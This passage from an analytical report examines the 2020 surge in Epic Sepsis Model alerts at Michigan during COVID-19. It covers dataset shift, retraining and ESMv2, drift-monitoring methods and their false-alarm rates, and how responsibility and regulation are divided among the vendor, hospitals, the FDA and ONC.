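A hospital could also have sent the alerts to a rapid-response team. Epic thought Michigan's threshold suited this arrangement. During the surge, such a team could have reviewed records from an office and called the ward only about the doubtful cases, so bedside nurses would not have been interrupted or had to put on protective equipment for the other alerts.

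Having staff in an office review the alerts would not have removed the work. At ten minutes per review, a hospital with 1,000 patients and the day-21 alert rate of 20.5% needs about 34 hours of reviewing a day, compared with about 16 at the old rate. That is more than four people on eight-hour shifts, in weeks when intensive care needed every experienced nurse. Singh told Piatek more generally that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. Unlike nurses at the bedside, reviewers in an office also have little information that the model lacks, because they are reading the same record.

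### Retraining, and ESMv2

Retraining addresses the cause directly, but it was the least available response in April 2020. Even with access to the weights, hospitals would have had very little data to refit them. Michigan saw about 56 sepsis cases a week before the pandemic. Three weeks at that rate gives about 170 cases for a model with more than 40 inputs, or roughly four per weight, too few to estimate the weights reliably. That might have been enough to adjust the model's constant, but doing so only helps if the scores still ranked patients correctly by risk.

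The labels would have been a problem too, because definitions of sepsis that rely on cultures and antibiotics work badly when doctors take few cultures and prescribe antibiotics as a precaution. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, argues that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change, so hospitals could only have adjusted their models for predicting death in retrospect. A model refitted to April's patients would have been wrong again once ordinary patients returned.

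Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation and retraining as responses to a "black swan" event and advise choosing according to the cause. In April 2020 the cause was still unclear, and only deactivation was possible without knowing it, so the pause was a reasonable first step. This reasoning is a weaker justification for leaving the alerts off, or for switching them back on unchanged, once outcome data had accumulated.

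A hospital can retrain ESMv2 on its own past patients before using it. ESMv2 uses 66 features in a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic told Wong and colleagues (2026) that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using ESMv2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original model.

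ESMv2 clearly ranked patients better than the original model at all four health systems in that study. At Michigan its AUC was 0.82, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of its alerts were correct. A hospital that retrains the model must also choose a definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the performance of one locally trained model varied substantially across three standard definitions.

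Neither Wong and colleagues (2026) nor Tuttle and colleagues tested ESMv2 under a sudden shift. Their data date from between August 2023 and March 2025, and sepsis at the four health systems stayed about as common as it had been historically. Local tuning might not help much in the first weeks of a new epidemic, because it fits the model more closely to a hospital's past patients, and the patients of April 2020 no longer resembled those earlier ones.

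## Detecting a sudden shift while a model is in use

Michigan learned about the additional alerts from its nurses. A monitoring system could have found the increase in the hospital's data, in some cases within a day. Finding out whether the model was still accurate would have taken much longer.

### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that hospitals can monitor a model's inputs and outputs, the importance of each input, and patient outcomes. The table covers three of these and adds staff reports.

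| What to watch | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of patients with a fever | Same day | A change in the risk that goes with given readings |
| Scores and alert rate | Same day | The same, and input changes that cancel out |
| Staff reports | Days to weeks | Patients whom the model fails to flag |
| Outcomes | Days to weeks after the alert | Sepsis that treatment prevented |

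A hospital could have counted the ESM's alerts every day of the surge. It could also have tracked the model's inputs, which arrive just as quickly and give more detail, since a jump in fevers and a jump in antibiotic orders have different causes. But neither measures accuracy. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) built a simulation from a survey on mental health among technology workers and gradually changed how strongly some answers depended on others. This exposed classifier weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not detect. These monitors compare inputs with earlier ones, so they do not detect a change in what the inputs mean if the inputs themselves still look normal.

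Confirming a sepsis case takes much longer than the six hours that the ESM's score covers. A hospital could apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to the patient's record some days after the alert. Billing codes come only after discharge, which for Michigan's sepsis patients meant a median of 11 days, and they don't include a time of onset. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) used discharge codes to label sepsis at two German hospitals, so they could not tell which alerts had come before the sepsis began.

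When a model suddenly loses much of its accuracy, most of the delay in detecting the loss comes from waiting for outcomes rather than from collecting enough cases. Suppose the positive predictive value falls from 12% to 6%. A hospital would need outcomes for about 150 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Before the pandemic, Michigan flagged about that many patients a week. Detecting a fall from 12% to 10% would take about 1,550 patients, or ten weeks at that rate.

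The treatment that an alert prompts also changes the outcomes. If 12 of 100 patients with alerts would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents three of those cases, the measured PPV is 9% instead of 12%, even though the alerts helped. An alert may also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and researchers often count that combination as sepsis. Ten such patients would raise the measured PPV to 19%. Silent scores, such as those Michigan collected during its pause, avoid both problems.

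### A control chart on the published alert counts

A control chart is one of the simplest monitoring tools and comes from factory quality control. It uses a baseline period to estimate the average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ of some measure, and it raises an alarm when a new value falls outside the limits:

$$\text{limits} = \bar{x} \pm 3s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

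The table applies this to the weekly figures in Wong and colleagues (2021), using the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case as the baseline. Bold marks the first week each measure crosses its limit.

| Measure | Baseline average | Standard deviation | Limit | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 10,194 | 113 | 9,854 (lower) | **9,830** | 8,593 | 6,861 | 6,634 |
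| Alert rate | 9.0% | 0.43 points | 10.3% (upper) | 9.4% | **10.6%** | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Alerts per day | 921 | 42 | 1,047 (upper) | 921 | 911 | 1,042 | **1,363** |

The alert rate crosses its limit in the week beginning on day 7. A hospital would have had that weekly average on day 14, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. But the hospitals had 911 alerts a day that week, slightly fewer than the baseline average, so the rate crossed its limit because the census shrank. A chart of the census, without any data from the model, would have raised an alarm a week earlier.

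The weekly average number of alerts does not cross its limit until the week beginning on day 21, when it is more than ten standard deviations above the baseline. Michigan paused its alerts at about that time, and the average for that week would not have been complete until day 28. A weekly chart of alert counts would therefore not have revealed the shift before the nurses noticed it. A daily chart might have, but Wong and colleagues did not publish daily counts.

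The two charts are more useful together. A rising rate with a flat count means that low-risk patients have left, as expected when a hospital has just cancelled surgery. When both rise, more patients are scoring above the threshold, and someone should check the model's inputs.

The date of the second alarm also depends on the method. On day 14 the count was only five alerts below the limit. Many control charts estimate the standard deviation from the differences between successive weeks, which lowers the limit to about 1,009 and raises the alarm a week earlier. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small excesses over several weeks and is better suited to slow drifts, would not have been faster. With the usual settings, it raises an alarm on day 14 for the alert rate and day 21 for the count.

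When the average and standard deviation are estimated from only eight baseline weeks, an ordinary week has about a 1 in 80 chance of crossing an upper limit set three standard deviations above the average. That is about one false alarm every year and a half for each measure. If the average and standard deviation were known exactly, the chance would be about 1 in 740. Both figures assume that weekly values follow a bell curve.

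The exercise also benefits from hindsight. The baseline ends exactly where the pandemic begins, and aligning the hospitals by their first case makes the change look sharper than it would have by calendar date. Pooling 24 hospitals removes most of the noise, too. The average hospital in the study had about 425 patients, and at a 9% alert rate, chance alone moves one day's rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Its upper limit for daily rates would be about 13%, and higher as the number of patients fell. A rate of 10.6% would not have crossed that limit, but the following week's 15.2% probably would have.

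### A monitor tested on the first wave in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a more elaborate monitor that works without outcome data. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. They monitored their own model, a neural network that predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. It uses 91 inputs, mainly laboratory tests, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data. They trained it on data from the years up to 2018 and simulated live use with data from 2019 and 2020.

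The monitor works in two steps. It first runs patients through a model trained on the earlier data and keeps only the model's output, which reduces 91 inputs to a prediction. It then compares recent outputs with earlier ones using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k$ measure how similar two outputs are, let $x$ and $x'$ be outputs for two earlier patients, and let $y$ and $y'$ be outputs for two recent ones:

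$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If nothing has changed, two recent patients are on average as similar to each other as a recent patient is to an earlier one, and the result is zero. The result grows as the two groups become less alike. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it performed best among several detectors on artificial shifts, which they made by adding random noise to the data or swapping inputs.

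The test used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, because the average stay was just under two weeks. A window of this length responds gradually to a sudden change. After three days, about a fifth of its data is new, and after a week half is.

Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with the earlier data, but with a moving window they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that reviewed its models once or twice a year could therefore have missed the surge.

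The Toronto data should have shifted less than the data the ESM used. The study covered only general medicine wards, so cancelled surgery would have had little direct effect on it, and its listed inputs did not include vital signs or most medication orders. A monitor on ESM scores would probably have had a stronger signal. Michigan could have built one, since it needs only the scores. Subasri and colleagues got their best results when they tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time. Michigan had roughly that many in eight days before the pandemic, but a 60-bed hospital would have needed far longer.

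The monitor did not react to every change that a doctor would consider important. Two of the hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015, a change that Finlayson and colleagues use as an example of dataset shift, but the monitor detected no shift. The new troponin values may have hardly affected predictions of death, or the monitor may have missed a real problem.

Subasri and colleagues also tested retraining after an alarm and found that it worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best schedule updated the model every 120 days with the previous 60 days of data, a period long enough to allow for late outcomes. Longer periods made the network forget what it had learned earlier. During the pandemic, they report, the updated model's AUC was 0.44 higher than that of a model that was not updated ($P$ = 0.007).

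The figure of 0.44 can hardly be right. The model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups described in the paper's text. Adding 0.44 to any of those scores gives more than 1, which is impossible, and subtracting it gives a model that ranks patients worse than chance. In the same study, training on data from several hospitals improved the AUC by about 0.04 to 0.05. The direction of the result may well be correct, but its size is unreliable.

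Even a real gain would not transfer easily to sepsis, because death in hospital, unlike sepsis, needs no definition and is recorded the same day. With a 60-day training period, an update in mid-April 2020 would also have used many patients from before the surge.

### How often monitors raise false alarms

A drift monitor that raises too many alarms creates the same problem as a sepsis model that does. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Raj Shekhar Singh, 2026; not the Michigan physician of the same surname) compared five common detectors on census records with 14 inputs. It simulated 30 days of monitoring with no change in the data and counted the days with an alarm. The table gives averages over five runs.

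| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 |
| Classifier that tries to tell new records from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, sorts an input into bins and compares today's share in each bin, $a_i$, with the reference share, $e_i$:

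$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The population stability index has a fixed alarm threshold, usually 0.2, whatever the sample size. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so at least one of 14 inputs will nearly always exceed 0.2. A hospital that used this index daily on a 30-bed ward would get an alarm practically every day.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did best overall. When Raj Shekhar Singh shifted the ages in the data, it detected the strongest drift on up to 90% of days. The classifier detected it on at most 46%, and MMD detected almost nothing. The MMD result does not contradict the Toronto study, which applied the test to a model's output, whereas Singh applied it to 14 raw inputs, only one of which had shifted.

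His false-alarm counts are probably too low, however. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30 even with a single input, but the last three detectors in the table averaged well under one false alarm. He also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but his detailed tables list identical counts with and without it. In principle, a hospital that tested 40 of the ESM's inputs separately every day at the 5% level would get about two false alarms a day without the correction. With it, the hospital would get a false alarm on at most 5% of days, or about 18 days a year, but would be slower to notice small changes.

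Results on medical data are somewhat more encouraging. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI after approval, applies the corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to 34 inputs and combines the results into a drift score. At the lower of its two thresholds, the score raised no alarms on batches from the same hospital and detected every batch of 500 or more patients from a different hospital. The researchers drew 100 batches of each kind, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test also compared two hospitals, so its results may not apply to a change within one hospital.

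*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes how a laboratory monitored a neural network used to look for remaining leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow. Over six months of routine use, 26 of 874 samples set off a drift alert, about one a week. The laboratory treated these as individual outliers. It counted a shift as real only if at least five samples deviated in the same direction on the same day, which never happened. A sepsis team could use a similar rule, with one threshold for checking individual cases and another for calling the committee.

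Many alarms detect a real change in the data that does not meaningfully reduce the model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined four datasets, one of them on hospital readmission of diabetes patients, in which the new data differed clearly from the old. All five standard detectors easily distinguished the old and new data, although the model's accuracy had not fallen by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for a harmful drop. A monitor on the ESM's inputs in March 2020 would likewise have raised an alarm whether the additional alerts were right or wrong.

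Some newer monitors try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that needs no outcome data and does not raise an alarm when a shift leaves performance intact. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests whether the model's error has risen too far above its normal level. The method guarantees a cap on false alarms and aims for a short average time to a correct alarm.

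*WATCH* (2025) also tries to identify the cause of a shift. It runs one monitor on the model's predictions and outcomes and a second on the inputs alone. If both raise an alarm, it diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. If only the first does, it diagnoses a concept shift. This rule would have worked badly in the surge because the inputs had certainly changed, so the diagnosis would have been covariate shift even if fever had also come to mean something different. The first monitor also can't be updated until outcomes are known.

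Alarm thresholds may need setting separately for each hospital. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used a CUSUM chart to watch for growing gaps in error rates between groups of patients in 48 simulated datasets. The chart missed eight of the 48 shifts and raised 27 false alarms. The results depended much more on which set of patients had been simulated than on which disease the model predicted. They concluded that a threshold tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another. Their data are synthetic, but real hospitals probably differ at least as much.

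Monitoring the AUC alone can miss a rise in alerts, even when outcomes are available. At the first of the two German hospitals, a community hospital, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found that the sepsis model's AUC stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 from 2018 to 2021, while the share of cases with an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. About 1.7% of cases involved sepsis in both years, so at most 14% of alerts could have been correct in 2018 and at most 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and they attribute it to a growing number of observations in each patient's record.

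A study of two hospitals reports no alert surge at either during COVID-19, which appears to contradict the American experience, but its figures are annual. If an alert rate doubles for five weeks, the average for the year rises by only about 10%. The community hospital's rate rose by 12% between 2019 and 2020, so its annual figures cannot rule out a short surge. At the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the rate fell slightly.

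Methods for training models to withstand future changes, which would reduce the need for monitoring, have not worked well for sepsis. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, predicted four outcomes in intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019. Sepsis prediction deteriorated the most, with the AUC falling by 0.09. Several of these methods performed about the same as ordinary training.

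### The checklist for hospitals

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2021 letter that describes Michigan's pause, is mainly a checklist of 14 questions about what may have changed. Three concern technology: new measuring devices, new ways of coding data, and new software. Six concern the population and setting, including new kinds of patients, new diseases, changes in how common a disease is, and new treatments. The other five concern behaviour, such as financial incentives, clinical routines, and the effect of the AI system on its users.

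For nearly every question, the letter assigns separate tasks to the hospital's AI committee and to front-line clinicians. The committee tracks planned changes, monitors accuracy and calibration, and makes it easy to report concerns. It should also acknowledge each report and tell the person who made it what it has done. Clinicians report when a model's output stops making sense or when their own practice has changed. The letter also suggests a remedy, most often recalibration or retraining.

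The technology questions would probably not have helped in March 2020, since the accounts of the surge mention no new device or software. Four of the others bear on it:

| Question | Answer in March 2020 | What asking it would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Has clinical practice changed? | Yes, hospitals were cancelling surgery | A warning before the alert rate rose |
| Is there a new disease? | Yes | A reason to set up a channel for reports |
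| Has the frequency of disease changed? | Yes, but nobody yet knew how much sepsis there was | Little until outcomes arrived |
| Are there new kinds of patients? | Probably | Little, because age and sex were poor clues |

The question about clinical practice would have been the most useful. The letter asks the committee to learn about major changes from the hospital's leaders, who knew in advance that operations would be cancelled. The committee could then have worked out how much the alert rate would rise for harmless reasons and looked for another cause of any further rise.

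The same question applies to standard order sets. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. They warn that routine orders can inflate risk scores. If a hospital had begun ordering the same blood tests for every suspected COVID-19 patient, its committee would have had a specific input to check.

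For new diseases, the letter recommends monitoring the model's performance and opening channels for reports from clinicians. Performance monitoring could not have produced an answer within four weeks. Michigan essentially found out through clinicians' reports, and it is unsurprising that the letter recommends them, because Singh co-wrote it after the pause.

The checklist hardly mentions regularly counting alerts, the easiest measure. It recommends tracking statistical changes in a model's inputs and outputs only after a hospital installs new record software. The software had not changed in spring 2020, so a committee following the checklist literally would have had no instruction to chart its alerts.

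Staff reports work best for detecting shifts that produce too many alerts. If scores fall instead, the model stops flagging some patients, and nurses have no excess alerts to report. At one of the Toronto hospitals, doctors changed how often they ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, and the mortality model's AUC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor detected the shift, but clinicians would have had little chance of noticing it at the bedside.

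## Who is responsible for monitoring a vendor's model

In April 2020, no organization had everything needed to notice, explain and fix the rise in alerts. Epic had the model and customers across the country. Each hospital had its own patients and alerts and, some days later, the patients' outcomes. Federal regulators had legal authority over medical devices and certified health record software, but they knew only what companies and hospitals told them.

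### What each could know in April 2020

| Organization | What it could have found out | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | How the formula would score a typical COVID-19 patient, and whether many sites had the same rise, if they shared their counts | Outcomes, and what staff did about alerts |
| A hospital | Its own alert rate, on the same day | Other hospitals' figures, and a way to refit the weights |
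| A regulator | Whatever companies and hospitals reported | Alert counts |

Epic's main advantage was that it could have pooled its customers' data. Chance alone gives the daily alert rate a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points at an average hospital in the 24-hospital study, but only about 0.3 points for all 24 together. The early rise from 9.0% to 10.6% was therefore about one standard deviation for a single hospital and more than five for the group. Hospitals also vary for reasons other than chance, so the real advantage is smaller. Epic would have needed only two numbers a day from each site, the census and the number of patients who reached the threshold.

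It isn't known whether Epic collected such numbers, though by May 2020 it was counting the COVID-19 patients whom hospitals scored with its Deterioration Index. A warning about the sepsis model could have given hospitals in many southern and western states weeks to plan for the extra alerts, because those states had their first large wave only in the summer.

Epic could also have tested the formula on typical COVID-19 symptoms before any American hospital filled up. Doctors in China had described the disease by February 2020, and anyone with the formula's weights could have calculated the score for a patient with a fever, fast breathing and a normal white cell count. This test would have shown that alerts were likely to rise, but not whether they would be correct.

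Finlayson and colleagues write that clinicians are generally responsible for identifying and reporting problems with AI systems. Under their checklist, those reports go to the hospital's AI committee. They also recommend that committees work with software developers, and note that vendors commonly provide updated local performance figures. But the checklist has no step for warning other hospitals or a regulator. Michigan's committee knew about the problem in April 2020, fifteen months before the New England Journal of Medicine published an account of it.

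The letter calls regulatory oversight of medical AI "inconsistent and undeveloped". It doesn't mention any report to a regulator about the Michigan alerts, though a Food and Drug Administration grant helped pay for the work. Someone may still have made one. The episode also would not have fitted easily into a reporting system built around injuries, since nobody has linked the extra alerts to harm to a particular patient.

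### What secrecy did and did not prevent

In 2020, a hospital could count its alerts, compare them with outcomes, change the threshold or switch the alerts off without knowing the model's weights. Epic has not published those weights, and critics often call the model a black box, but this secrecy explains less of what happened that year than one might expect.

The weights matter more for finding the cause. In a logistic regression, the sum that produces the score (the log-odds) is a weighted total, so a change in its average splits exactly into one part for each input:

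$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum_i w_i \,(\bar{x}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_i^{\text{before}})$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of input $i$ across patients. For example, the share of patients with a fever might rise from 10% to 25% and the share with an antibiotic order from 40% to 50%. Without the weights, an analyst can see that both rose but cannot compare their effects. If the weights are 1.1 for fever and 0.3 for antibiotics (invented figures), fever adds 0.165 to the average and antibiotics add 0.03, so fever adds more than five times as much. This calculation is only a first guide, because alerts depend on the patients near the threshold rather than on the average. To count the alerts that each input caused, the analyst would have to recalculate individual scores.

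Epic said in 2021 that hospital administrators had the full formula on their own systems. If that was already true in 2020, Michigan could have done this analysis, and the main obstacles were time and staff during the surge. Even a hospital without the formula could have estimated it. A hospital with 500 patients, each scored every 15 minutes, collects 48,000 scores a day along with the inputs that produced them. Regressing the scores on the inputs would give rough estimates of the weights. They would be rough because the software rounds scores to whole numbers and may transform inputs in ways the hospital can't see. A contract might also forbid estimating the formula this way.

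Secrecy was a bigger obstacle for people outside the hospitals. Researchers and regulators who have only the published papers cannot work out which input drove the 24-hospital counts. Because independent researchers could not test the formula on public intensive care records, Yang and colleagues had to build replicas.

Before ESMv2, a hospital could not retrain the model, even if it knew every weight. It could have built its own model alongside Epic's, but few hospitals had staff free to do that in April 2020.

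Making the model public would not have prevented the surge in alerts either. The SIRS checklist is public, and most COVID-19 patients in the Michigan cohort met its criteria, so alerts based on it would probably have surged too.

### Central maintenance and local control

One argument for leaving maintenance to the vendor is that it can pool cases from many hospitals. Three weeks of sepsis cases from Michigan alone were too few to refit the weights, but twenty hospitals of that size would have had about 3,400 cases, or more than 80 per weight. Central maintenance also leaves one version to test instead of hundreds, and it serves hospitals that have no analysts. Pooling would require a common definition of sepsis, however, and Epic and the Michigan researchers did not agree on one.

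Hospitals can reply that the same model behaves very differently from place to place, as the variation in the ESM's AUC and in ESMv2's thresholds showed. A correction that suited New York in April 2020 could have caused harm elsewhere. If Epic had lowered the model's constant enough to halve every patient's odds of sepsis, a patient with a score of 6 in a hospital with no COVID-19 cases would have dropped to 3, and the hospital would have lost that alert for no reason.

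Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different jobs. Noticing a shift is easier with pooled counts, which contain no patient records. Deciding whether to pause the alerts or raise the threshold depends on how many nurses are on duty and what else they have to do, and only the hospital knows that. Refitting the weights requires many cases from many sites, and the new version then has to be checked at each hospital before it goes live. Epic could have noticed the shift in April 2020 with very little data from its customers, which makes this job the clearest gap in how the work was divided.

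The gap is harder to close because neither vendors nor hospitals benefit from reporting problems. A vendor that announces a problem with its own product gives competitors an argument against buying it, and a hospital that changes an alert setting gains nothing by publishing the change. The main reason to involve a regulator is that it could require both to share what they know.

### Sepsis alerts as medical devices

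The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

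The law's criteria were open to interpretation, and the FDA took years to settle its reading. It issued a draft in December 2017, a revised draft in September 2019 and the first final guidance in September 2022, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). When Michigan paused its alerts, Epic and its customers therefore had the statute and a draft to go by.

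The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, lists among its examples of device software a function that analyzes a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a health professional. The FDA says such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive. It also fails the fourth because the alarm supports a time-critical decision, and the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind the alarm.

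The guidance doesn't name any products, and its recommendations are not binding, but its description closely matches what the ESM did at Michigan and Saint Louis. Epic could perhaps argue that its model predicts sepsis over the next six hours and does not detect it, but that argument looks weak given the other examples. The FDA is willing to leave alone some software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it treats the same software as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It also treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure as a device.

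More openness from a vendor would not change this result, because a time-critical alert fails the fourth criterion however well the vendor documents it. To help developers meet that criterion, the FDA recommends that software explain its basis in plain language, "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", and describe the development data well enough for a clinician to judge whether the data resemble the local patients.

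The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the new version keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a cut in regulation. Sepsis alerts fit that reading because, as Faruq and Deoras explain, the agency removed time-critical decisions from its interpretation of the third criterion but still considers them under the fourth.

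None of this would have required anyone to notice the rise in alerts in 2020. The guidance separates devices from other software but does not require hospitals or vendors to count alerts. Device makers do have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. But the ESM was calculating its scores as designed, and a jump in alerts that annoys nurses is not obviously a malfunction that could injure someone. Even if a company had treated it as one, it would have filed a report only after a hospital complained.

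The guidance also recommends that software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. That check works one patient at a time. A temperature of 39 °C is ordinary in a hospital, but in April 2020 an unusual number of patients had one.

The FDA's concern about time-critical software also differs somewhat from what happened at Michigan. Faruq and Deoras describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse when there is no time to think. It can lead staff to follow bad advice or to miss a problem the software did not flag. The Michigan nurses apparently trusted the alerts too little to be at much risk of following bad advice. Missing a problem is the bigger danger when a dataset shift lowers scores, because staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

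### Certification rules for predictive tools

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also oversees hospital record software through a certification program. Certification is voluntary for developers but hard to avoid. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), health care providers must use certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. In ONC's survey data, 99% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2024.

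No certification rule on predictive models was in force in April 2020. ONC adopted one, HTI-1, in 2023. Healthcare Dive reported that from the end of 2024 developers would have to let selected users at each customer see how a predictive tool should be used, its known risks, and how the developer maintained and updated it. People in the field call this information a "model card". *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, adds that developers had to publish a summary of how they managed the risks of their predictive tools, including their validity and reliability, review it every year, and give ONC detailed documents on request.

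Even if HTI-1 had existed in 2020, it would not have required Epic or a hospital to notice the additional alerts. Its annual review covers a document about risk management rather than the alerts themselves, and could easily have missed a surge that built up over five weeks. But a hospital that read how Epic maintained the model could have learned in advance whether anyone at Epic was watching for such changes, and arranged its own monitoring if nobody was.

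These duties will have lasted about two years. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that from 28 December the revised criterion no longer requires any model-card information or risk management for predictive tools. ONC dropped only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to drop 34, but it carried out its plan for predictive tools.

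ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* page presents the change as a way to reduce developers' costs and support innovation. In the proposal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for model cards, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was.

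The Epic case gives some support to each side. A card written by Epic would presumably have listed the AUC from Epic's own documents, which was well above what Michigan measured and could have misled a hospital about how well the model would work on its patients. But if the card had also explained how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset, a careful reader could have guessed that the figure would not hold for early warning. A card helps a hospital decide what to test, but ONC is right that it can't replace the test.

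Commenters also warned that the rule would move work from developers to hospitals instead of removing it. Legal 500 expects many of the dropped functions to depend on contracts and advises providers to review theirs. According to National Law Review, customer contracts, FDA requirements where they apply, and nondiscrimination law still bind the developers of predictive tools. A contract could require the vendor to tell all its customers when several of them report a sudden change in alerts, which neither HTI-1 nor the FDA's guidance did. A large health system can probably negotiate such a clause, but a hospital with 25 beds has much less bargaining power.

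### Whether hospitals have the staff

If monitoring falls to hospitals, it matters how many of them use predictive sepsis alerts and have people to check them. Dantes, Kaur and colleagues, in *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, analysed a survey that the CDC required of hospitals enrolled in its safety network. It covers practice in 2022 at 5,221 hospitals, 97% of those enrolled. One third had an alert based on a predictive model, while 65% had one based on the SIRS criteria. (A hospital could have both.)

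The table gives results by number of beds. The last column is calculated from the share of hospitals with a sepsis committee and the share of those committees that review how well the hospital identifies sepsis early.

| Beds | Hospitals | Predictive-model alert | IT, analyst or similar support for sepsis work | Committee reviews early identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 1,580 | 21% | 47% | 41% |
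| 26–50 | 618 | 28% | 56% | 51% |
| 51–100 | 703 | 30% | 69% | 63% |
| 101–250 | 1,301 | 39% | 75% | 71% |
| 251–500 | 759 | 45% | 83% | 76% |
| Over 500 | 260 | 54% | 89% | 82% |
| All | 5,221 | 33% | 65% | 60% |

Large hospitals were two and a half times as likely as the smallest to use a predictive model, and nearly twice as likely to have resources to support their sepsis work. Sepsis program leaders had dedicated time for the job at 78% of the largest hospitals and 35% of the smallest. But small hospitals are so numerous that they still make up a large share of users. Multiplying out the table gives about 1,700 hospitals with a predictive alert, of which about 720, or 42%, had 100 beds or fewer.

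The survey had no question on whether hospitals tested their models on local patients, before or after switching them on. The last column is the closest measure, but it probably overstates how much hospitals checked their models, because a committee can review early identification by looking at how quickly nurses act without measuring a model's accuracy. The support column is also broad, because its question covered training as well as analysts. Nobody verified the hospitals' answers. The survey also doesn't show which vendor's model a hospital used.

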